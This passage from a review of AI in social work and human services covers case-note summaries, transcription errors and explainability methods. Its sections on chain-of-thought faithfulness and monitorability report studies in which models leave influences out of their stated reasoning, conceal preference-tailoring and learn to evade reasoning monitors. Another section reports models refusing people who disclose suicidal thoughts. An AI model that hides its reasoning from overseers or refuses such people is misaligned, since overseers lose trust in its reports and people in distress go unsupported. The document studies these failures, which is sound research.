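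One caseworker wanted to read as much of a client's history as possible, so that the client would not have to repeat a traumatic story. Another preferred to focus on how the client was that day, because it seemed unfair to judge someone on an incident from months ago. If a model's summary left out an old crisis, the first caseworker would see a serious gap and the second might see good judgement. An explanation of why the model left it out would not settle who was right.

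They agreed more about walk-in clients, who come for immediate help and may see a different caseworker each time. A summary for these clients should include safety concerns, mental health diagnoses, housing status, upcoming appointments and referrals. With this list, a caseworker who knows nothing about the client can notice that a summary leaves out housing, but not that it lists only two of three referrals.

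The caseworkers thought summaries would be most useful for walk-in clients. They may see up to 60 in a day and have time to read at most about five recent notes for each, even when the file covers several years. One caseworker said that a summary could stop them from referring a client to a service that had already failed to help. Summaries should therefore be compared with a quick look at a few notes, and even an imperfect one could easily contain more of what matters. But a summary of the whole file may give caseworkers the impression that nothing important remains, whereas after reading five notes they know they haven't read the rest.

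Nelson and colleagues also tested summaries that Llama 2, an older open model, wrote for five clients. They used software to measure how similar these were to summaries by two people. The model's summaries generally matched the human ones more closely than summaries of different clients matched each other, but much less closely than the two people's summaries of the same client matched each other.

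These scores don't measure omissions. A summary that leaves out an assault could still match most of a human's wording and score better than one that includes every important fact in different words. The caseworkers' main worry, that a summary would miss something important and a client would lose out on a service, therefore remained untested. Some caseworkers said they might not trust the summary and would go back through the notes anyway, which would remove much of the time saving.

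The researchers then considered placing the summary beside the notes and linking each sentence to its evidence. Their first attempts to automate the links did not work well. Such links would help a caseworker check what the summary contains, but the caseworker would still have to read the unlinked notes to find what it omits.

### AI notes of social work conversations

Social workers in Britain already widely use tools that record and summarise conversations. The charity CARE (2026) reports that 85 local authorities use them for social care, citing research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. The institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law.

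The interviews revealed both time savings and errors. In *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026) writes on behalf of the institute that these tools could let social workers spend much more time with the people in their care. But CARE also reports "gibberish" in records and false warnings of suicidal thoughts.

Missing context and false statements about suicide can have the same cause. Some tools use a language model to fill in likely words when a recording is unclear or contains a long silence. The model has not received what the person said, so it guesses. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that Ellen Lefley, deputy legal director of the legal charity JUSTICE, describes this as building in a risk of invented statements by design. It is not clear whether this caused the false statements about suicide.

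As with probation summaries, only someone who was at the meeting could recognise such a sentence as false. An explanation might make it more convincing to anyone else. If the error occurred during transcription, the transcript would contain the false words, and the tool could faithfully cite them as the source of its summary.

This could have serious consequences in the family courts. According to a lecture on family justice published in April by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), court documents frequently contain AI-generated content, partly because social workers use transcription tools. To obtain a care order, a local authority must first prove that the case meets a legal threshold of harm to the child. In Lefley's example, part of that proof is a parent's supposed thoughts of suicide, which the parent denies having mentioned. The recording would show whether the parent mentioned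 them, but some tools delete recordings within 30 days as standard.

If the audio is deleted, a parent could also falsely claim that an accurate record was wrong, knowing that no recording exists to contradict them. Lefley notes that the police and the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings criminal cases in England and Wales, stress the importance of keeping the original audio when AI transcribes it. She recommends that judges, social workers and families help set a standard for family cases that also accounts for privacy and storage costs.

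Lefley's September 2026 warning is a legal argument that draws on the institute's interviews and contains no error rates. Those interviews, with 39 people, can show that errors happen but not how often. To measure the rate, researchers would have to compare a sample of notes with the original recordings before the tools deleted them.

Until someone does this, the reported errors may be unrepresentative, because social workers are more likely to notice and remember a bizarre sentence than a missing one. In the evaluation of AI-written medical summaries mentioned earlier, clinicians found about nine times as many omissions as invented statements. If social work notes are similar, omissions are much more common in them than the false statements that make headlines.

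Social workers' checks are also likely to vary. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that social workers take full responsibility for what the tools produce but differ significantly in how reliable they think the tools are. A social worker who trusts the tool may read its notes less closely. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* reports that councils have adopted the tools partly because of staff shortages and heavy administrative workloads. These pressures also leave social workers less time to check the notes.

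An individual social worker would find bias even harder to catch. Social Work Today reports that the institute's researchers also warned of biased summaries and pointed to a study of long-term care records in England. If a tool tended to describe one group's needs more mildly than another's, each summary might seem reasonable to the social worker reading it. The pattern would emerge only when someone compared many summaries of similar cases.

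AI notes can also include context that a person missed. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave an AI note-taking tool to four South Korean social workers who support older people at home. Over two weeks, the social workers reported that it showed them information they had missed during interviews with clients. Four people's impressions are limited evidence, but anyone who writes up a conversation from memory will forget some of it. A fair test of these tools would therefore compare both the AI's notes and the social worker's own notes with the recording.

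## Do the technical methods show why a model gave its answer?

The notes given to the Canadian child welfare model contained some of the clues it missed. A faithful explanation could have shown that these clues had no effect on its answer. Researchers have developed three main types of method that might provide such an explanation. Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. Self-explanations are the reasons a language model writes for its own answer. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study a model's internal computations to find what produces its behaviour.

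These methods need different kinds of access. A service that rents a closed commercial model can send it prompts and read its answers, but can't inspect its parameters or follow its calculations.

### Feature attribution

Suppose a tool reads a two-sentence case note and estimates the risk to a client on a scale from 0 to 1. Sentence A is "Her ex-partner came to the flat on Tuesday." Sentence B is "A court order bars him from visiting." The estimate is 0.2 if the tool receives neither sentence, 0.5 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 0.8 with both.

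Together the sentences raise the estimate by 0.6, but how to divide this between them isn't clear, because a visit is more alarming when a court has forbidden it. A adds 0.3 on its own but 0.5 if B is already included. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a team's earnings among its members, averages what each sentence adds over every possible order of adding them.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
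|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

For a note with n sentences, write X for the full set, S for a selection that leaves out sentence i, and v(S) for the model's output when it receives only S. The credit for sentence i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ X∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

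The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the selected sentences come before sentence i. The second is what sentence i adds to the selection. With two sentences, each order has a weight of one half, as in the table.

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) applies this formula to language models. The formula is appealing because it guarantees certain properties of the scores. They add up to the total change in the output, here 0.6. Two sentences that have the same effect in every selection get the same score, and a sentence that never has any effect gets zero.

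A method that needs less computation removes one sentence at a time and records how much the output changes. It would give A 0.5 and B 0.3. These add up to 0.8, more than the 0.6 to be divided, because the method counts the combined effect of the visit and the court order twice.

Removing entries one at a time can also miss a fact entirely if the file repeats it. If two entries both record the ex-partner's visit, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. The Shapley value works better, but it splits the credit between the two entries. Each mention of the visit gets 0.18 and the court order gets 0.23, so the order now ranks first, although the visit matters as much as before.

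*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs carry overlapping information. The evidence for language models is still preliminary. In one test, researchers made ten slightly altered copies of a small language model and ranked the words in a sentence by how much attention each copy gave them. "Extremely" ranked above "poor" in about half of the copies.

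### Which parts, and of what?

The scores can also change depending on how someone splits the text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists word fragments, whole words, sentences, documents and retrieved passages among the possible units, none of which is the natural one.

Suppose B affects the estimate only when all seven of its words are present. If the tool scores those words separately but keeps A whole, A makes its larger contribution of 0.5 only when it comes after all seven, which happens in one-eighth of the possible orders. A's score therefore falls from 0.4 to 0.325. B's words together score 0.275, nearly as much as A, but each scores only about 0.04. A screen that highlighted high-scoring parts would show the visit brightly and the court order hardly at all.

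Real clinical text causes similar problems. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026), word-level scores highlighted isolated words instead of the phrase "admit for observation". Deleting words also creates incoherent notes that no clinician would write. The classifiers still made confident predictions about some of these notes, which distorts scores based on them. LIME, a popular method, deletes words at random, so its explanation of a note can change between runs.

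*CafGa* (2025) is a tool that lets users divide a text into words, sentences, paragraphs or phrases they choose. Participants rated explanations that people had made this way as the most helpful in 64% of comparisons. This suggests that sensible units make scores easier to read, though an explanation that people find helpful may not be faithful to the model.

The method also needs a number to divide up, but a summary is text. Naudot and colleagues therefore run the model on each selection of the input and measure how similar the resulting text is to its summary of the full input. The scores show which sentences pushed the model toward that summary. They don't show which sentence led to a particular word, such as "friend", unless someone designs a separate measure for that word.

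Language models add another difficulty because they can give different outputs for the same input. The formula uses most selections more than once, and if the output for a selection changes between uses, the scores may no longer add up. Naudot and colleagues restore the guarantee that they do by storing the first output for each selection and reusing it. But that output depends partly on chance, so a new set of runs could produce different scores.

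The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as notes get longer. A note with 10 sentences has 1,024 possible selections, and one with 20 has more than a million. Naudot and colleagues also test a shortcut that calculates scores within a small group of neighbouring sentences, then moves the group along the text. With groups of three, a 20-sentence note needs at most 144 selections. However, the scores may no longer add up to the total, and sentences with equal effects may get unequal scores.

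A service that rents a closed model could use these methods because they only require sending many altered prompts. It would have to pay for each run and repeatedly send parts of a sensitive record to the supplier. The service could also train a second model to stand in for the closed one, as in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026). The associations this finds between sentences and outputs may not be causal, and the stand-in may not behave exactly like the original.

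These methods can only score text that is in the model's input. If the court order expired last month but the notice is in another file, the scores for A and B remain 0.4 and 0.2. If the notice were in the input but didn't affect the answer, it would at least get a score of zero, though much of a long file would too.

### Testing whether written reasons are faithful

A caseworker can ask a model why it gave an answer. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. To test whether these stated reasons are faithful, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced the answer, so they introduce it themselves.

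In a typical hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again with a cue added, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the cue probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasons mention the cue. If the cue changes 100 answers and the reasons mention it in 25 of those cases, the mention rate is 25%.

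Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They found that suggested answers and other biasing features of a prompt regularly changed models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention these features. The models instead wrote plausible reasons for the answer the bias favoured.

Even models trained specifically to reason often leave out what influenced their answers. When a hint influenced the answer in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily a faithful one. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than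 2% of the time.

Newer results vary widely. Young ran the hint test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The overall rate at which a model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Almost half the time, the models did not mention hints that play on their tendency to agree with the user. This matters to caseworkers because they may reveal their own opinion when they ask about a case.

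A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in the answer. A short answer may also have room for only a few reasons. In either case, a caseworker who sees only the answer gets less information than the reasoning contains.

The exact rates depend on the method used to judge whether a passage mentions a hint. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The large differences between models are therefore more reliable than any single figure.

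### When the influence comes from a document

In most hint tests, the cue is in the user's message. Tools in human services may instead find a relevant passage in a case file. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the cue's location affects what the reasoning reveals.

The researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people might disagree, such as whether a county board should support resettling Afghan refugees. They added information about the user's preferences, such as their politics, either in the user's message or in what looked like search tool results. This information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. When an answer matched the preference, the researchers checked whether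 the model's reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer.

For all 15 models, this decision appeared in the reasoning less often when the preference came from the search tool than when it came from the user's message. The share of answers that followed the preference without the decision appearing in the reasoning was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference came from the search tool. The decision also appeared less often when the model had to infer the preference.

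Suppose a family's file contains several emails from a manager who wants staff to close cases faster. A tool might recommend closing the case and give only reasons about the family's progress. Gema and colleagues did not test this situation, but their results suggest that the emails' influence would be harder to see in the tool's reasoning than the influence of the same request typed by a caseworker.

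Telling the model to name its sources did not reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and say how it shaped the answer, the gap between the two channels narrowed on seven models but widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the reasoning disclosed less about preferences in the user's message. A service that adds "cite your sources" to its prompt can't assume it will learn what influenced the answer.

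The researchers used one language model to judge the reasoning and the answers, and a second to check the first. The two agreed substantially but not perfectly, and the second reproduced the main findings.

Better prompts can also make explanations more convincing without making them more faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own answer changed. Larger models succeeded more often. When prompted to build their edits around a rationale, the models made smaller edits that better matched the evidence people would pick out, but these edits changed the answer less often.

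### What written reasons are still good for

An incomplete explanation can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, if the model's explanation for rating a patient as at risk is the patient's age, an observer should be able to guess its rating for a younger patient.

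They tested this on 18 models, with 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, income, employment and moral dilemmas. Other language models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. If these predictions were right a share p₀ of the time without the explanation and p₁ with it, the gain is

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.3, because 9 of the 30 percentage points of error have been removed. The actual gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that gave the same answer, so they seem to contain some information that an outsider could not work out. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped people predict a model's behavior.

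But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle that it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

These gains show that explanations help people predict the model's answers, but they don't show that the answers are right. A caseworker might learn to predict that a tool will keep recommending the distant pantry without learning whether her client can get there. The cases were also short profiles with a few named factors, much simpler than most case files.

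AI developers use software to check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the reasoning worked substantially better than monitoring only actions and final outputs in almost every setting. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Asking the model follow-up questions also helped, but less so when the monitor could read only the reply and not the reasoning behind it. This is a reason for caseworkers to be cautious when they ask a chatbot to explain itself.

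The advantage may be smaller when the influence comes from a document. Gema and colleagues tested whether monitors could detect when models had tailored their answers to a preference. Giving a strong monitor the model's reasoning improved detection slightly when the preference was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when it came from the search tool. With a weaker monitor, detection improved slightly in both cases.

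*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging whether reasoning is suitable for monitoring by checking whether a person can follow it and whether it contains everything needed to reach the output. The second check could help reveal contextual gaps, because complete reasoning in the pantry example would have to state the assumption about transport. But even complete reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

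### Reasoning is becoming harder to monitor

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several laboratories, described the ability to read a model's reasoning as useful but fragile. It warned that models might learn to hide their reasoning or do more of it without writing it down.

Leading models now show signs of this. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor did, and is less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that the model is less likely to break safety rules overall, so a model whose reasoning is harder to read does not necessarily behave worse.

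*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have disclosed. GPT-6 Astra can do far more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind has called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it says the reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, but its internal tests show less unfaithful reasoning in more capable ones.

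Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which readable reasoning can be unfaithful:

- The model has already settled on an answer, and the reasoning justifies it afterwards.
- The model needs the extra computation that writing provides, but the words don't describe that computation.
- The wording carries hidden information that an ordinary reader can't see.

A hint test mainly detects the justifications. Researchers can test whether the model depends on what its reasoning says by altering the reasoning and seeing if the answer gets worse. They can look for hidden information by paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether performance drops. No single test covers all three, and no leading developer publishes results from a full set of these tests.

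A service that rents a closed model can always ask the model for its reasons, which is by far the cheapest method, but the service usually can't get the full reasoning. Developers have some reason to withhold it, because rivals could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and governments, but a benefits office would probably not qualify.

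### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability begins with the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token. Researchers can treat each list as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. They might average the positions for messages that describe an emergency, do the same for routine messages, and find the direction from the routine average to the emergency average. If new emergency messages also lie further along that direction than new routine ones, the model's internal numbers distinguish between the two, whatever answer it gives.

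Technical methods could reveal that a model received a fact but did not use it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave small language models 400 patient cases. A physician wrote half of them, and the rest came from real messages in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Other physicians had agreed that 144 were hazardous.

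In its answers, the model Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards. The researchers trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, on the model's internal numbers. When given a random hazardous case and a random harmless one, the probe scored the hazardous one higher 98% of the time. This suggests that the model often had the information needed to recognise a hazard, even when its answer did not flag one.

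The gap may be smaller than it looks. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were in the physician's invented cases, while most of the harmless cases were real messages. A probe that only distinguished invented cases from real ones would have scored about 83% on the same measure. The researchers also searched the model's answers for particular terms, so they may have missed answers that described a hazard in other words.

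Finding information about a hazard inside the model did not make the output easy to correct. The best adjustment to Qwen's internal numbers fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards and undid 4 of 65 correct detections. Another method identified 3,695 internal features associated with hazards, but strengthening the top 20 had no effect. In a different model, built around medical concepts that people can adjust, the best adjustment fixed 17 of 85 missed hazards and undid 25 of 47 correct detections, which was no better than adjusting concepts at random.

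A probe might still be useful for alerting a caseworker when the model's internal numbers resemble those for a dangerous case, even though its summary sounds calm. But someone must first collect labelled examples of the danger, so the probe checks only for the kinds of problem people thought to include.

### Attribution graphs

A direction shows that the model contains some information, but not how it led to the answer. An attribution graph tries to trace that route for one prompt. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes the main steps:

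1. Researchers replace parts of the model with components that imitate them but use many separate features, most of which are inactive at any moment. One feature might respond to mentions of eviction, for example.
2. They run the prompt through this replacement model and record which features become active.
3. They draw arrows from the words in the prompt to the features, between features, and from the features to the next word of the output. The weight of an arrow is the activity of its source multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. A feature with activity 2 and a connection of 0.3 contributes 0.6.

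People then have to work out what the features represent. This is laborious, and researchers have begun to use language models to do it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that the resulting labels were useful, but the test covered only one model and 15 reference graphs.

The graphs are also approximations. *ADAG* (2026) explains that researchers could test connections directly by changing parts of the model and observing the result, but this takes a lot of computation, so recent studies often estimate the effects instead. Even with estimates, one graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on a powerful data-centre chip in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Graphs for text may be quicker, but at that rate, making one for each word of a 200-word case note would take almost three days in total.

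A service can't use these internal methods on a closed model. It could use them on an open model it ran itself, if it had the expertise. For now, they are mainly useful to developers and researchers trying to understand a recurring failure, rather than to a caseworker trying to understand one answer.

### A test on suicidal disclosures

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) used internal methods to study a failure that matters greatly to crisis services, in which a chatbot refuses to engage with someone who tells it about suicidal thoughts. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a person who discloses distress is usually seeking support.

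The researchers gave eight language models posts from three datasets: 1,504 posts from a Reddit community for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 social media posts from a self-harm dataset, and 243 posts about self-harm from X. Each model received every post on its own, with labels that identified suicidal or self-harm content, with a protocol written by clinicians, and with both the labels and the protocol.

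Another language model, GPT-5-nano, assessed the replies without information about which model or version had produced them. It recorded whether each reply was a refusal to engage and checked it for 29 possible problems, such as ignoring signs of suicide risk or giving inaccurate information. A reply with at least one problem counted as risky.

On their own, the models produced many risky replies. On the Reddit posts, the share ranged from 18% to 64%. Only a few models refused often, so most risky replies came from models that did engage. The most common problem was that replies overlooked what the person had disclosed.

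The researchers then examined the internals of six open models. Without using any examples about suicide or self-harm, they found a direction that separated ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones. In the two models that refused most often, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, this direction also predicted which disclosures the models would refuse. Most of the other models refused too rarely for a reliable test.

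To find out whether this mechanism contributed to the refusals, Goel and colleagues suppressed it in those two models. They tested each model on a set of posts that included every disclosure it had originally refused. Refusals fell sharply, but the replies that replaced them were often worse.

| Model and posts | Refusals before | Refusals after | Risky replies before | Risky replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
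| Phi-4-mini, Reddit | 35% | 19% | 45% | 71% |
| Phi-4-mini, self-harm dataset | 37% | 14% | 35% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini, X | 40% | 10% | 27% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Reddit | 34% | 0% | 48% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-harm dataset | 30% | 1% | 31% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, X | 39% | 0% | 22% | 22% |

The share of risky replies rose in five of the six comparisons and stayed the same in the other. The models also became less likely to name the risk of suicide or self-harm. A similar change in a random direction had much less effect on refusals, which supports the conclusion that the researchers had found a real cause of the refusals. But the replies also had problems with other causes.

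Giving the models only the labels did not reliably help either. Four of the eight models gave risky replies to the Reddit posts significantly more often, and none did so significantly less often. The share of Gemma-3-27B's replies to the X posts that contained inaccurate information rose from 14% to 63%. Some replies suggested irrelevant sources of support or an inappropriate level of emergency response.

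The clinicians' protocol was much more effective. It gave the model instructions for acknowledging distress, asking about immediate safety and directing the person to human support, depending on the level of concern. On its own, it significantly reduced risky replies in 22 of 24 comparisons between models and datasets. It also reduced refusals in the models that refused most. With both the protocol and the labels, risky replies fell in all 24 comparisons.

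The protocol helped not only by reducing refusals but also by changing what the model wrote when it did reply. When the researchers partly restored the refusal mechanism in Phi-4-mini while it followed the protocol, refusals of Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but risky replies rose only from 2.9% to 3.7%.

Some of the improvement probably came from the overlap between the protocol and the scoring. The protocol includes an instruction to respond to signs of suicide risk, and the judge lowers a model's score if it doesn't. The posts were also single messages, whereas danger may become apparent gradually in a real conversation. Goel and colleagues had clinicians review their findings but did not ask people in distress whether the replies helped.

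The researchers' attribution graphs are weaker evidence than the suppression tests. They cover 20 replies from three smaller models, because the tools needed were not available for the main models. For one of the three, the researchers had to use a different model as a stand-in. The graphs suggest that concepts related to suicide can be active while other concepts steer the reply toward hedging, an apology or a generic letter of support. This fits the other findings, but the researchers describe the graphs as exploratory and do not claim that they show causes.

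A service that rents a closed model could not repeat the internal analysis, but it could put a similar protocol in the prompt. On the Reddit posts, the protocol reduced risky replies from 39% to 3% for GPT-4o-mini and from 18% to 2% for Gemini-3.8-Flash, the two closed models among the eight. On the X posts, it made almost no difference for Gemini until the researchers also told the model that the posts described self-harm.

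## What has human-centred explainability offered?

Human-centred explainability starts from the people who need an explanation and what they want to do with it, whereas the technical methods start from what researchers can compute about a model. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes this as a move from asking whether an explanation is faithful to the model to asking whether it is useful to a person.

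One of their scenarios, adapted from studies of older adults, shows how the two can differ. Margaret, 72, has an app that tracks her symptoms and medication. The app suggests that she raise something with her doctor, and she asks what she said that was worrying. It replies with her fatigue frequency, average blood pressure and medication score. The figures are accurate, but they confuse her, and she says nothing at her next appointment.

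Human-centred researchers would therefore start by finding out who needs information, what they need to know, and what they need it for. Margaret, for example, needs to know what to tell her doctor. A caseworker with a few minutes per client needs to know whether to act on a recommendation and what to check first.

### Explanations built around questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treat an explanation as an answer to a question. They listed the questions that existing technical methods could answer, sorted them into nine types and discussed them with 20 people who design AI products at IBM. For a tool that recommends food pantries, a caseworker might ask:

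| Type of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | What data did the model learn from? |
| Output | What does "recommended" mean here? |
| Performance | How often do its recommendations work out? |
| How | How does it choose between pantries in general? |
| Why | Why did it recommend pantry A for this client? |
| Why not | Why didn't it recommend pantry B? |
| What if | What would it recommend if the client had no car? |
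| How to be that | What would have to change for it to recommend B? |
| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the recommendation? |

The interviews produced 170 questions that users ask about AI products, and the nine types covered 124 of them. The designers also explained why the purpose of a question matters. One worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users wanted to know the reason for a predicted delay because they could solve some problems with a phone call but could do nothing about the weather.

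*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which designers first collect users' questions, then choose the techniques that answer them. The researchers demonstrated it on a tool that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

Questions about input seem the most promising for finding contextual gaps. Liao, Gruen and Miller had training data in mind, but a caseworker also needs to know what was in the prompt. Suppose the officer reading that a man is "staying with a friend" could click "What did the tool read?" and see "Today's transcript only". She would learn that the tool had not read the court papers, even if she had never heard of Mark. The answer would also be reliable, because it would come from the software that assembled the prompt rather than from the model's account of itself.

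A language model will answer any of the nine questions, which makes this approach look easier than it is. Its answer to a "why" question is a self-explanation, which may leave out what actually influenced the output. The answer to a "what if" question is more reliable if the software changes the prompt and runs the model again, because the caseworker then sees what the model does with the new fact.

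### Why this and not that

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews social science research on how people explain things to each other. As Liao and colleagues summarise it, people select one or two causes from many, adapt the explanation to what the listener already believes, and contrast what happened with something that could have happened instead. For example, someone who asks why the tool recommended pantry A usually wants to know why it recommended A rather than B.

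A good contrastive explanation might read: "A has more food. For a client without a car, the recommendation would be B." The second sentence is the valuable one because it shows the caseworker which fact to check.

However, a contrastive explanation depends on which alternative the reader has in mind. Pantry B is an obvious alternative to Pantry A. But the officer would have to ask why the summary called Mark a friend and not a co-defendant, and she would think to ask that only if she already suspected he was one. If she asked why it called him a friend and not a relative, she might learn only that the man had used Mark's first name.

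Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, propose combining reasons with counterfactuals (how the output would change if a fact were different) and a statement of the model's confidence. They draw on experiments in which people used a model's predictions to guess strangers' incomes. In one, participants saw how the model's confidence would fall if a person were divorced instead of married. Counterfactuals like this made their guesses more accurate than those of participants who received no explanation.

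In another experiment, a sentence stating the model's confidence was more useful than a chart of factor contributions in helping people decide when to follow the model. But neither made their final answers significantly more accurate. The researchers thought this was because the same cases were difficult for both people and the model. A caseworker may do better, since she often has information about her client that the model lacks. But the model's confidence doesn't account for that information. For example, the model could be very confident in pantry A because it has assumed that the client drives.

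### Evidence for and against each option

A tool could also leave out the recommendation and set out the evidence for and against each option. A designer interviewed by Liao and colleagues, who worked on a tool for doctors, said that doctors disliked explanations that amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". The designer said doctors already knew how to choose a treatment and wanted help with everything around that decision. The designer also suggested that users who wanted to counter their own biases might want "both positive and negative evidence".

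A tool might show a caseworker that pantry A has more food but is far from a bus stop, and that pantry B is near the client's home but sometimes runs out, without recommending either. She would have to compare them herself, which would probably make her think about how the client travels. That takes time, though, and another designer reported that doctors most wanted a tool that didn't interrupt their work.

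This format could also mislead. For the man staying with Mark, the evidence in favour might be that he has somewhere to sleep and sounded relaxed about it. The space for evidence against would be empty, and a busy officer could easily take that to mean there are no problems. The interviews show that some designers think users want this format, but they don't test whether it improves decisions.

When users are still learning the job, supporting their decisions may also matter more than explaining the model. *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (2026) suggests that, from a learner's point of view, explanations of the model "may not even be needed". A new caseworker might learn more from a list of things to ask a client about than from an explanation of how the tool chose a pantry.

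### Looking outside the black box

In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) argue that opening the black box is the wrong expectation for language models. They describe asking ChatGPT to summarise one of their papers. It invented the authors' names, which was obvious to them. It also gave the paper's framework three dimensions instead of two, which Ehsan nearly missed. Although he is an expert in explainable AI, he had no way to find out why the model had made either mistake.

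Users can't inspect the most popular models, and Ehsan and Riedl think access would be of little use to most people anyway. Researchers might discover what activates neuron 2142, for example, but that wouldn't help a student decide whether to trust a summary. The model is also only part of the system. People decide what to ask it and what to do with its answers, and events it has no information about can make a good answer a bad one.

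Some researchers in human-centred explainability would judge an explanation by its actionability, or what a person can do with it. The person might change the input, contest a decision or learn when not to use the tool. Many explanations fail this test because they give users information that they could already guess, can't use or can't easily verify.

The formal argument about missing context is another reason to look outside the model. Ehsan and Riedl describe three alternatives. One is to show people how their colleagues have used the tool, which Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Expanding Explainability*, call social transparency. The system records who did what with each recommendation, when and why. In their example, a salesperson follows the price an AI tool suggests and loses the sale. The tool had listed the main factors behind its price, but records of colleagues' decisions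 would have shown that most colleagues had rejected its prices and that a director had sold at a loss because the pandemic had cut clients' budgets.

A caseworker might see that seven of the last ten colleagues rejected pantry A, and that one of them noted that the Saturday bus no longer stops there. Such a note can contain facts the model never had, so the formal limit on explanations does not apply to it. It could also preserve the kind of local knowledge one senior worker used to choose between parenting workshops.

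But the caseworker can't learn from the note whether this client has a car. She may also follow the majority when her client is an exception, and notes about why colleagues rejected a recommendation could reveal private facts about other service users.

The evidence for social transparency comes from interviews in which 29 people who use or build AI systems discussed the sales scenario, which the researchers had invented. Ehsan and Riedl later write that the records helped people calibrate their trust in the AI, but discussing an imaginary system cannot establish that.

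### Showing the weak points

The second alternative is to show users where a system is likely to fail. Ehsan and Riedl call these weak points "seams". They arise where designers' assumptions don't match the conditions in which people use the system. For example, a map of the places in a house without Wi-Fi helps people decide where to sit, even though it doesn't improve the signal.

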